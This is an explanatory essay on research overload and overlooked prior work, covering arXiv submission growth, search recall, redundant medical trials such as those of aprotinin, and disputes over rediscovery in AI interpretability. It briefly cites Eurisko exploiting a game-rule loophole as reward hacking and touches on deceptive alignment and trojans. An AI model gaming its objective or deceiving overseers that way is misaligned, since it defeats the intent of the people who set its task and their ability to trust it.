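# Keeping Up with the AI Literature: Repeated Results, Missed Contradictions and Attempted Remedies

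## Why nobody can read all the relevant research

Anyone who starts work on a research question needs to know what others have already found. This has become difficult in artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers publish far more than one person, or even a large institute, can read. People who study the risks of AI have the same problem across more fields. To judge whether a chatbot could talk its users into false beliefs, for instance, an analyst needs to know both the computer science of chatbots and the psychology of persuasion, and few people follow both.

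A *prior result* is a finding, proof or argument that somebody had already published or posted when new work on the same question began. *Unknowing repetition* means redoing the work behind a prior result without knowing that the result exists. *Unknowing contradiction* means asserting or relying on a claim without knowing that there is published evidence against it. Repetition mostly wastes time and money, but contradiction can do more damage, above all in a *risk analysis* (an estimate of how likely a harm is, how it could happen and how severe it would be), because everything later in the analysis then depends on the bad premise.

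In a *replication*, researchers deliberately repeat a known study to test whether its result holds. Replications are rather uncommon in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) attribute this to incentives, because a researcher has a much better chance of publishing a new method than a re-implementation and benchmark of an existing one. Unknowing repetition can provide the same evidence as a replication when two teams get the same answer, but only if somebody notices both papers.

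Authors also repeat themselves deliberately. Some publish the same result twice (duplicate publication), and some split one study into several papers ("salami" publication). Readers may then mistake one set of data for two independent confirmations.

Reading more would not prevent all wasted effort. Karl and colleagues mention GoogLeNet and VGG, two neural networks for recognizing images that separate teams developed in parallel. Neither team could have looked up the other's finished result before starting. Researchers also can't read about failures that nobody writes up. Karl and colleagues argue that much expensive computing goes into trying what others have already tried, and they liken the field to a learning algorithm that never gets negative feedback. Neither case involves a prior result as defined above, because there was no published result to find.

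### How many papers appear

The most convenient record of growth comes from arXiv, a free server founded in 1991 where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighboring fields post *preprints*, papers they make public before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, reports 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double and then about two years to double again. In October 2026 they reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although arXiv had begun that month to limit how much each author may submit. A year at October's pace would bring about 506,000 submissions, roughly a sixth of the 2,980,812 that arXiv received from 1991 to March 12,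 2026, according to its statistics page *Monthly Submissions* (2026).

Computer science accounts for a large part of this. *Article statistics for 2025* records 136,823 computer science papers for the year, plus 15,395 cross-lists, papers that belong primarily to another field but also appear under computer science. The monthly list for cs.AI, arXiv's computer science category for artificial intelligence, grew from 169 entries in *Authors and titles for cs.AI in Oct 2016* to 1,704 in *Authors and titles for cs.AI in Oct 2022*, 3,769 in *Authors and titles for October 2024* and 4,912 in *Authors and titles for October 2025*.

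Most of the psychology and neuroscience that a risk analyst might need is not on arXiv, because researchers in those fields use other preprint servers or submit directly to journals. According to a *Nature* estimate reported by the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), the most popular preprint servers together will receive more than 900,000 papers in 2026, a quarter more than in 2025 and about twice as many as in 2022. (A paper posted on two servers is counted twice.) Preprints make up a little over a tenth of all manuscripts and peer-reviewed articles, which would put the total for 2026 near nine million.

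### The dispute about the rate

Nobody doubts that the number of AI papers is rising. How fast is another matter, and the published answers are far apart.

An economist who writes on Substack as paulgp tested whether AI tools had sharply increased the number of papers. Since paper counts were rising long before those tools existed, he compared growth rates before and after 2024. Annual growth on arXiv rose from 14% to 19% for economics papers and from 9% to 14% for statistics. In machine learning, where he expected the biggest jump, it was 18% in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026. Other reports about arXiv's own figures describe much faster growth. Avasthi (2026), a blog post opposing arXiv's new limit, and The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, both say submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026, whereas growth of 18% a year would have multiplied them by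 1.4.

Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, wrongly attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole. arXiv's list for computer science in *Authors and titles for September 2024* has 10,517 entries. Six times that is about 63,000, far more than the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in all fields in September 2026. The Insider also reports that submissions doubled in the other categories. This is slightly too high, because if the total not quite doubled while one category grew sixfold, the rest must have grown by less than that.

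So the sixfold figure is for cs.AI, and the 18% is for a different category. arXiv's category guide, *Computer Science*, defines cs.AI as all areas of AI except some that have their own categories, including machine learning, so the categories can grow at very different rates. A change of fashion may partly explain the difference. Of the first fifty titles in *Authors and titles for July 2026*, the cs.AI list for that month, 23 contain "agent" or "agentic", the current terms for programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Researchers may well file such papers under cs.AI, where in the past they would have chosen machine learning.

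The two counts also measure different things. paulgp counts papers posted on arXiv, by the month in which each first appeared. The sixfold figure is for submissions, some of which moderators reject or move to another category. The difference could be large, because the cs.AI lists grew by only 30% between October 2024 and October 2025. The July 2026 list, with 4,580 entries, is shorter than the October 2025 list, though it may not cover the full month. The list totals also appear to include papers cross-listed from other categories, so the number of papers with cs.AI as their primary category could be rising much faster than the totals. Neither The Insider nor Gault gives the two numbers behind the sixfold figure, so the gap remains partly unexplained.

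Even the word "submissions" is ambiguous. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page describes the monthly series as new submissions received, but the running total must exclude rejected papers, because adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv migrated from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles available to readers.

Counting papers by the wrong date can exaggerate the growth of a field. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, counted arXiv papers in high-energy physics theory and found that they rose from 780 in December 2024 to 1,192 in December 2025. A commenter pointed out that the search might be using the date of the latest revision, so that a paper submitted in the summer and revised in December would count as a December paper. By original submission date, the two Decembers had 815 and 855 papers, a rise of 5% rather than 53%. paulgp warns against the same mistake.

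On a yearly basis the counts compare as follows.

| What the count covers | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions to arXiv | Sept 2016 to Sept 2024 | 10% | Boboris |
| All submissions to arXiv | Sept 2024 to Sept 2026 | 40% | Boboris |
| Submissions to cs.AI | Two years to Sept 2026 | Over 140% | Avasthi |
| Papers listed in cs.AI | Oct 2024 to Oct 2025 | 30% | *Authors and titles for October 2025* |
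| Machine-learning papers posted | 2024 to 2026 | 18% | paulgp |

The lower figures are more relevant to someone trying to keep up, because they count posted papers, and nobody has to read submissions that moderators reject. Even at 18% a year, though, the number of papers posted each month doubles in a little over four years, with no matching increase in the time available to read them.

### What one reader can cover

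October's 42,152 submissions come to about 1,360 a day. A person who reads eight papers a day, at an hour each and with no time for other work, covers about 0.6% of them. Reading every paper once would take 170 such people, working weekends.

Even arXiv's cs.AI category alone is too much for one person to read. Its list for October 2025 averages 158 papers a day, and someone who reads eight a day covers 5% of them. Reading only the abstracts, at two minutes each, would still take more than five hours a day, and that covers only new papers. At eight papers a day, one person would need about 47 years to read the computer science papers of 2025.

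In practice people search, and the measure of a search is its *recall*, the share of all relevant works that it finds. A recall of 95% sounds excellent. Suppose, though, that a risk analysis depends on *n* prior results and that the search finds each of them with probability *r*. If the finds are independent of one another, the probability of finding all of them is *r* multiplied by itself *n* times, and the probability of missing at least one is

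1 − *r*ⁿ

With *r* = 0.95 and *n* = 20 this is 1 − 0.36, or about 64%. The analyst with the excellent search has more likely than not missed something that the analysis depends on. Other values:

| Recall | 5 prior results | 20 prior results | 50 prior results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |

To bring the risk of a miss down to 5% for twenty results, the search would need a recall of 99.7%.

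The independence assumption is false, because papers that a search misses tend to have something in common, such as a technical term that the searcher did not know or a database that the searcher did not open. Suppose that fifteen of the twenty results come from the analyst's own field and are always found, while the other five come from psychology and share a term that the analyst has a one-in-five chance of not knowing. Average recall is still 95%, and the expected number of misses is still one per analysis. The chance of missing at least one result falls from 64% to 20%, but every search that fails misses all five psychology results. For these values of *r* and *n*, the true probability of missing at least one result can be anywhere from 5%, if each search finds either all of the results or none of them, to 100%, if every search misses exactly one.

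Researchers reviewing the literature have more trouble noticing a missing field than a missing paper. If they miss a few scattered papers, they tend to find out, because the papers they did find cite the missing ones. But when a search misses everything psychologists have written on a question, the remaining papers may all agree with and cite each other, without any sign of a gap.

The formula also assumes that the conclusion depends on every prior result. Some results change an estimate only slightly, and missing one of those does little harm. The chance of a wrong conclusion is therefore lower than 64%, which is the chance of missing at least one result. How much lower depends on the analysis.

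### How a result gets missed

The obvious cause is the number of papers. A relevant paper can be in the right database and contain the right search terms, but appear on page thirty of the results, where nobody looks. More time or more staff would fix this, at least for a while.

Extra reading time doesn't help researchers find relevant work described in terms they don't search for. In 1981 and 1982, a program called Eurisko, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won the US championship of a science-fiction fleet game by exploiting a loophole in the rules. AI researchers now call this specification gaming or reward hacking and treat it as a central safety problem. In his 1983 paper, Lenat presents Eurisko as a program that learns new heuristics, so someone searching for "reward hacking" has no reason to come across it. Vocabulary differs even more between disciplines. A psychologist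 and a machine-learning researcher may study the same thing for decades under different names, or use the same name for different things.

Relevant research is also spread across separate venues. Machine-learning researchers publish at conferences and on arXiv, psychologists publish in journals, and a good part of the work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) appears on the Alignment Forum, a moderated website that a search of journal databases will not cover. Even one discipline can be scattered. Just to count economists' working papers, paulgp had to consult arXiv, the National Bureau of Economic Research (which takes papers only from its own affiliates), the journals of the American Economic Association and SSRN, a commercial server. SSRN publishes so little about its holdings that he pieced its totals together from old snapshots in a web archive. One of his readers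 then asked why he had left out RePEc, another index.

These causes combine. An AI researcher who has never heard the psychologists' term for something has probably never read their journals either. If someone supplies the term, a search for it returns thousands of papers that the researcher has no training to sort.

### Whether most papers need reading at all

The totals overstate how much a researcher needs to read, because most papers are irrelevant to any given question and many are not worth reading for any purpose. The first fifty entries of the cs.AI list for July 2026 include papers on pedestrian traffic, advice for farmers and hardware code. Someone studying the risk that AI systems deceive their overseers can skip all of these and read the one on lie detectors. Many other papers can be skipped because they are poor. Gault reports that arXiv has noticed an increase in "thin papers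 of narrow scope" and in salami papers, and that arXiv attributes much of the low-quality material to a fairly small group of authors. If most of the extra submissions are of this kind, the number of results worth knowing has grown far more slowly than the number of papers.

Karl and colleagues cite a review of machine-learning models for detecting coronavirus disease or predicting its course. The review began with 2,212 studies, kept 62 after screening for quality, and found that none of the 62 models was clinically useful. Karl and colleagues also cite a check of machine-learning competitions, which found that the winner's lead was smaller than the measurement noise in several cases.

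But somebody had to go through the 2,212 studies to find this out, and the doctor could rely on the review only because a team had already written it. Selecting papers means less reading but more screening, and every paper with little to offer adds to the screening, even if the number of good papers stays the same.

Analysts also have to choose what to read from the title, abstract, author, venue and number of citations. These are decent guides to whether a paper belongs to a known topic and whether other people think well of it, but poor guides to whether it contradicts something the analyst believes, particularly if the contradiction is in a secondary experiment that the abstract leaves out. Citations are the worst guide for new findings, which have none yet, and selecting by them favors claims that are already popular.

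Waiting for peer review is another common filter. 72news.ru reports that the neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and colleagues compared about 73,000 biomedical preprints with the versions that journals later published. The main conclusions changed substantially in only 10% of cases, which suggests that a reader who ignores preprints loses time and gains little accuracy. However, the comparison covers only abstracts. It also excludes preprints that no journal accepted, so it does not show how many bad ones readers avoid by waiting.

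Estimating a filter's recall, the share of relevant papers it finds, requires a second search by someone else. Suppose one person finds 40 relevant papers, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first person found 24 of the second person's 30, so the first search has a recall of about 80%, and there should be about 50 relevant papers in total, including four on neither list. This method also assumes that the searches are independent. Two machine-learning researchers who use the same search terms will miss the same psychology papers, and their lists will overlap so much that the estimated recall will be close to 100%.

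## Medical trials repeated after the answer was known

Medical researchers have measured how often their colleagues overlook earlier studies. They could do this because medicine tests treatments in randomized controlled trials, and trials of one drug are often similar enough to combine. In these trials, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison group, which may get a placebo or another drug, and compare the outcomes. Combining the results lets researchers work out when the answer became clear and how many trials came after that.

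### How to date an answer

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. In a *cumulative meta-analysis*, researchers put the trials in order of date and recalculate the estimate after each one. For every trial *i* they take the effect *y*ᵢ, usually the logarithm of an odds ratio, and its standard error *s*ᵢ, which indicates how far chance may have shifted the result. An odds ratio of 1 means that the treatment makes no difference. If the outcome is something bad, such as death, a ratio below 1 means that the treatment helps. After *k* trials, the simplest combined estimate is a weighted average:

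(*w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*y*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ), where *w*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ²

Precise trials, mostly the large ones, therefore get more weight. The standard error of the average is 1/√(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. The answer counts as settled once the interval excludes "no difference" and further trials barely change the estimate.

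Suppose that every trial of some drug finds an odds ratio of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale.

| Trials combined | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 to 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.44 to 0.57 |

One trial leaves open whether the drug works, and four show that it does. The other sixty only make the estimate more precise.

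In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues applied the method to heart attack treatments. *Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020) summarizes the result for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown a consistent reduction in deaths. Another 25 trials, the last in 1988, enrolled 34,542 patients, 93% of the total, and hardly changed the estimate.

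The date of an answer is less exact than it sounds. Lau and colleagues calculated theirs with hindsight, nineteen years later. Checking after every trial also makes a false positive more likely. If a useless drug is tested at the usual 5% level after each of ten equally large trials, there is about a 19% chance of seeing a "significant" effect at least once. Some researchers therefore use trial sequential analysis, which requires stronger evidence at the early checks.

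Later studies can also weaken an apparent answer. Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, describe studies of broken upper arms in which surgeons fixed the bone with either a plate or an internal nail. Studies before 2000 suggested that nailing led to more repeat operations, but in later studies the difference was no longer statistically significant. Such cases were uncommon among the cumulative meta-analyses they collected, and many more had stable results.

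### The aprotinin trials

Aprotinin is a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. In 2005 Dean Fergusson and colleagues published a cumulative meta-analysis of 64 trials from 1987 to 2002 that compared it with a placebo or no active treatment. The outcome was whether patients needed a blood transfusion. According to Kim and Hasford, the odds ratio had stabilized at 0.25 by the twelfth trial, published in 1992. The upper end of the confidence interval never rose above 0.65 after that. If 60 of 100 patients need a transfusion without the drug, an odds ratio of 0.25 means that about 27 need one with it.

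Another 52 trials followed. Some were probably under way already in 1992, but that can't explain trials that began years later.

On average, the trial reports cited only 20% of the relevant earlier trials. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, a page for general readers, adds that this share fell from a high of 33% to 10% in the most recent reports. None of them cited the existing *systematic reviews* of aprotinin, whose authors find and select studies by a stated, repeatable procedure.

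Fergusson and colleagues also found that only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients, 28 times the median. Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, checked a review by Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of health care. He found that the review's largest study, also with 1,784 patients, was observational and should not have been included among the randomized trials. The identical number suggests that this is the same study. If so, researchers had a respectable reason not to cite it.

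### How many earlier trials researchers cite

Aprotinin could be an extreme case. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) measured citation across medicine, using 227 meta-analyses published in 2004 that covered 1,523 trials. They treated each meta-analysis as a list of the trials on one question. For each trial, they took the listed trials that were more than a year older and calculated the share that its report cited. The median was 21%. Larger trials were not noticeably more likely to be cited. Of the 1,101 reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23% cited none and another 23% cited one.

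The median number of earlier trials cited was two, regardless of how many existed. Two is 40% of five trials but only 4% of fifty, so the share cited falls as the number of earlier trials grows. The 21% figure is therefore a suitable baseline for another field only when the questions being compared have similar numbers of earlier studies.

The same measurement for 580 trials of cardiovascular drugs, published between 1982 and 2011, was 25% and did not improve after 2005. Authors were also 1.45 times as likely to cite an earlier trial if its results agreed with their own. For a risk analyst, this is worse than random omission, because anyone who follows the references in these papers will see too little of the evidence against the papers' conclusions.

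The newest large study has more encouraging results, but it counts citations of systematic reviews, not of individual trials. Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, examined 4,003 trials on questions that already had a Cochrane review. The share that cited any systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% since 2020. Clarke, Chalmers and colleagues (2024), in *Reports of randomised control trials (RCTs) should begin and conclude*, found a similar rise in small samples from five leading journals. Three of 26 trial reports used systematic reviews in their introductions in 1997, and 21 of 34 did in 2022.

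These figures don't show whether the 21% has improved. An author who cites one good review in place of fifty trials scores zero on Robinson and Goodman's measure but may know all fifty. But an author can also cite a review without having used it to decide whether the trial was necessary. Kim and Hasford report a check of 637 late-stage trials published in three leading journals from 2016 to 2018. Fewer than 7% explicitly gave a systematic review as the reason for the trial.

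### Whether the researchers knew

A missing citation is weak evidence that researchers didn't know about an earlier trial. Robinson and Goodman could not find out why researchers left trials out, and they note that the researchers may have considered them when planning the study. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog on academic publishing, points out that people who write meta-analyses may also count more trials as relevant than the people who run trials would. Science News' *Citation amnesia* suggests that researchers may also leave out earlier work to look more original. Robinson and Goodman found that some reports claimed to describe the first trial of a treatment when many had preceded it.

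In a 2005 survey summarized by Kim and Hasford, 11 of the 24 researchers who responded said they had known of the relevant Cochrane review when they designed their trial. Cochrane had later added their trials when it updated those reviews. The other 13 come closest to having repeated work unknowingly, although they may have known of the individual trials from other sources. The sample is tiny, but asking researchers gives better evidence of what they knew than counting references.

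Researchers also repeat trials when they know about the earlier ones. Lund, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies*, cite work on one treatment for which more than half of the new trials referred to an existing systematic review, and the number of trials rose after a review appeared. The researchers who studied these trials defended them because the earlier ones were poor and doctors had begun to treat new groups of patients. In another case that Kim and Hasford summarize, a review in 2000 questioned whether more trials were needed on preventing pain from injections of the anesthetic propofol. Researchers ran 136 more, and only 36% of these used the best known treatment as the comparison or included children, as the review had recommended. Better search tools would not have prevented trials by researchers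 who had already read the review.

### Whether the later trials were wasted

In 2009 Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou claimed that up to 85% of clinical trials are wasteful. Kim and Hasford explain that this figure covers waste of every kind, including poor design and poor reporting, combined across the stages of research. If, for example, half of the remaining research is lost at each of three stages, the total loss is 87.5%. People sometimes misread the 85% as the share of trials that repeat known results.

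Estimates of repetition alone depend on when a question is considered settled. For drugs against Alzheimer's disease, one team classed 5.6% of trials as redundant by a lenient criterion and 42.6% by a strict one. Another study found that in eight of 13 treatment comparisons, between 12% and 89% of patients had taken part in potentially unnecessary trials. Three of the highest figures did not change when the author allowed for the time researchers need to learn of published results, so this delay doesn't explain all of the repetition.

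The best argument for later trials is that they can reveal harms. A few hundred patients may be enough to show that a drug reduces bleeding, but deaths are rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 4% to 6%, a trial needs about 1,900 patients in each group, while the median aprotinin trial had about 64 in total.

Aprotinin did turn out to have a safety problem. Fergusson, Hébert and Mazer (2008), in *A comparison of aprotinin and lysine analogues in high-risk cardiac surgery*, assigned 2,331 heart-surgery patients to aprotinin or to one of two other drugs that reduce bleeding. The researchers stopped the trial early because more patients in the aprotinin group were dying, and the drug left the market. If research on aprotinin had stopped in 1992, doctors might have kept using it without knowing this risk.

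The warning, however, came from a far larger trial with a different comparison, not from the small trials. Rosén found that none of the randomized trials in the Cochrane review was large enough to detect a difference in mortality, and several meta-analyses of small trials had even suggested that aprotinin reduced deaths. Dean Fergusson, who had counted the redundant trials, led the larger trial, and he evidently knew what earlier researchers had and hadn't established. So the possibility of harm justifies another trial, or a deliberate replication, by researchers who know the earlier work and can say what it leaves open, but not another small placebo comparison by a team that hasn't checked that work.

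According to Kim and Hasford, the effect of tranexamic acid, one of the two comparison drugs, on transfusions became statistically significant with the third trial, in 1993. By 2011 there were 129 trials, averaging 81 patients each, but the drug's effects on blood clots and deaths were still uncertain.

The harm from aprotinin is disputed. *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk* (2013), a meta-analysis of 31 studies, suggests higher mortality in patients at low or intermediate risk but not in those at high risk. Fergusson and colleagues had studied high-risk patients.

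### What carries over to AI

Cumulative meta-analysis could work for some AI research, such as experiments on whether chatbots change people's opinions. But aprotinin was the same molecule in 1987 and 2002, whereas developers replace their AI models within months. Repeating a 2024 experiment with a 2026 model partly tests something new, so it shouldn't be counted as redundant. The researchers still need to know about the earlier experiment, because otherwise they can't tell whether a different result comes from the new model or from a change in method.

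Other AI results don't fit the method at all. One correct proof settles a mathematical question, and there is nothing to average.

Measuring citation is also harder in AI. Robinson and Goodman took their lists of relevant trials from 227 existing meta-analyses. Without such a list, nobody can count the relevant studies that a paper leaves out. They also ignored trials less than a year older than the one they were checking. In AI, the same allowance would excuse researchers from knowing much of the work on a new topic.

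Another difference is that a redundant medical trial exposes patients to risk and may leave some of them without a treatment that works, while a redundant AI experiment mostly uses up computing and staff time. Medical researchers also need approval from an ethics committee before they start, so the committee can ask what is already known. However, Kim and Hasford report that a 1997 Danish rule requiring applicants to review the literature systematically first has since lapsed.

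It is harder to tell whether anyone has made a comparable measurement for AI or psychology. Lund and colleagues found 69 studies of redundancy or of the use of earlier research, but they searched only for health research. Two of the 69 come under "mental health and neuroscience". One of these is the count of Alzheimer's trials, which is little evidence about laboratory neuroscience. Only two of the 69 reported no problem, and one of those covered various sciences besides health care. Lund and colleagues warn that journals may have been more willing to publish studies that found redundancy.

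They also had trouble finding the studies, because researchers on this subject have no common name for it and mostly work in separate groups. Hans Lund had experienced this himself. In 2013 he proposed the term "evidence-based research" for basing new studies on systematic reviews, then discovered that Karen Robinson had defined the same term in her 2009 doctoral thesis.

In *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that researchers who cannot survey the literature risk duplicating earlier work, but they do not measure this duplication. They used a language model to extract 308,802 claims from 31,741 papers and to group claims about the same thing. If the claims were dated and someone checked the groupings, the collection could provide lists of earlier findings like those Robinson and Goodman took from meta-analyses.

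## Interpretability research and the charge of rediscovery

Such lists don't exist for most questions in AI, so the evidence that AI researchers overlook earlier work comes largely from individual complaints. Many of these concern *interpretability*, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs.

A neural network is a long series of calculations. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these numbers are called *activations*. Engineers can read every activation without knowing what it means. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to explain a network's behavior by working out what its internal parts do. They have found, for example, that language models contain "induction heads", components that continue repeated patterns. Given the text "ABABA", these components locate an earlier "A" and the "B" that followed it, then make "B" the likely next letter. Many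 of these researchers fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they hope to lower the risk by understanding how models work.

### Casper's charge

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* on the Alignment Forum. He argued that people who study interpretability for AI safety had isolated themselves from other researchers and reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work.

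His first example is the search for simple programs that a network might be running. To explain a network mechanistically, somebody has to propose such a program and then check whether the network is running it. In a comment under the post, Casper said that safety researchers need automatic ways of proposing these programs and could take them from other fields. Program synthesis and the translation of programming languages already have textbooks (he named Qiu, 1999, and Gulwani and colleagues, 2017). Zhang and colleagues (2019) had extracted decision trees from neural networks, Verma and colleagues (2018 and 2019) and Trivedi and colleagues (2021) had converted networks into short programs, and Ren and colleagues (2021) had translated them into symbolic graphs. Casper thought some of this research was ahead of the safety community on the community's own goals. Another commenter objected that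 safety researchers had often compared their work to reverse engineering compiled software. Casper replied that they had used the comparison as an analogy and had not taken any methods from it.

He also objects to new names for old problems. Safety researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. They explain this by *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Other machine-learning researchers already called this kind of mixing "entanglement" and had a literature on how to train networks without it. According to Casper, that literature had produced useful methods and the safety community had not. He writes that the difference in vocabulary had confused and limited him.

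A reader added another case in the comments on *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. Safety researchers had developed "causal scrubbing", which tests an explanation by swapping out the activations that should not matter if the explanation is true. The reader thought this was closely related to work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, which the safety community did not seem to have engaged with much.

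None of these examples identifies a finding that one group published and another later obtained again without knowing it. They are about tools and warnings that the safety researchers could have used. Treating two ideas as one can also hide a real difference. Elsewhere in the same series of posts, Casper compared deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it can pursue other goals, with trojans, which are hidden behaviors that a specific trigger sets off. A commenter pointed out that a deceptive AI might act gradually, without waiting for a single trigger. Casper agreed and said he would add the point to the post.

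### How the two communities formed

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the isolation to a shift from studying image models to studying language models. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was studying networks that classify images. He wanted to distinguish his work from the most common way of explaining such networks, saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. His approach was new in image research, but much less so in research on language models, which he and his colleagues turned to a year later.

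Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses of the internals of neural networks trained on language since 2016. They had their own workshop from 2018 and a track at their field's main conference from 2020. They had already studied single neurons and the attention patterns through which a model draws on earlier words, and had trained many *probes*, simple classifiers that test whether information such as a word's grammatical role can be read from the model's activations.

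The mechanistic researchers mostly came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some of them opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know this community existed. The mechanistic researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers weren't on the forums because they weren't interested. Popular guides for newcomers often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, which left out the first five years of the NLP work.

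When the mechanistic researchers began submitting papers to conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Saphra and Wiegreffe's most specific example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, attributes this technique to a paper from the same year, but two other teams, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

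Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from NLP, so they belong to one side of the dispute, and a selection of social media posts can't show how common the problem was. They also sort papers into the two communities by the authors' backgrounds and contacts, so two papers with identical methods can end up on different sides. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives much the same history and adds the mechanistic researchers' reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

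The two groups have since moved closer together. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, invited academic and industry researchers to a joint meeting. Potts drafted *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) as his contribution to the meeting. He is one of the three researchers whose work the reader of Casper's post had considered neglected.

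### Sparse dictionary learning from 1996 to 2023

One method has a history long enough to test the charge properly. *Sparse dictionary learning*, also called sparse coding, is an answer to the problem of polysemantic neurons. If single neurons have no clear meaning, perhaps particular combinations of neurons do. The method looks for a large "dictionary" of such combinations, called directions, and describes each activation as a mixture of a few of them:

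**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Here **x** is the list of activations, **d**₁ to **d**ₘ are the learned directions, and *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are weights of zero or more, almost all of them zero. The training program chooses the directions and weights that make the following sum as small as possible on average, where **x̂** is the mixture on the right-hand side above:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

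The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using many directions. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate description. For an activation of strength *a* along a single direction of length 1, the best weight is *a* − λ/2, or zero if *a* is below λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak directions and somewhat understates the strength of strong ones. Partly for this reason, newer versions limit the number of active directions in other ways.

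*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives this version of the formula, apart from a constant that the full method adds to the mixture. In one of the paper's experiments, each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers and the dictionary has 73,728 directions, of which about 160 (roughly 0.2%) are active at a time.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the method in 1996 to explain vision. They applied it to small patches of natural photographs, and the learned directions looked like short edges at various angles, similar to the patterns that make cells in the visual cortex respond. Computer scientists later found faster algorithms. The original procedure solves a separate minimization problem for every input. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this by using a small network to calculate all the weights in one step. Andrew Ng described sparse autoencoders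 in lecture notes from 2011.

In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and recovered the separate senses of ambiguous words. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In 2023 two teams, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, published the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular in AI safety.

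At each of these steps the researchers knew their predecessors. Arora and colleagues credited Olshausen and Field. Olshausen co-wrote the 2021 paper, which followed earlier work on word embeddings. Cunningham and colleagues cited that paper, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were building on much earlier work on dictionary learning and on the disentanglement literature that Casper had accused safety researchers of neglecting. So the charge of unknowing repetition fails for the best-known method in the field. A fairer criticism is that the 2023 papers did not cover all the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven NLP papers from 2018 to 2023 on sparse representations and describe the subject as a longstanding interest of NLP researchers.

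Later papers differ on where the method comes from. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) names Arora and Yun in its first sentence. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) cites a follow-up by Olshausen and Field on the visual cortex and a 2006 paper on faster algorithms. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) attributes sparse autoencoders to Ng's lecture notes and cites neither the vision research nor the papers by Arora and Yun. Its references lead back to 1996 only through the 2023 papers.

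Jørgensen and Hansen also came close to repeating more recent work. They use labeled texts to match autoencoder features to concepts, and write that they know of no earlier dedicated attempt at such supervised labeling. More than a year before, Kantamneni and colleagues had used 113 labeled datasets to find the features that best separate texts with a given property from texts without it. Jørgensen and Hansen do not cite this work, which is relevant to anyone designing a labeling method even though its purpose was to build classifiers rather than name features.

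### Comparisons with simpler methods

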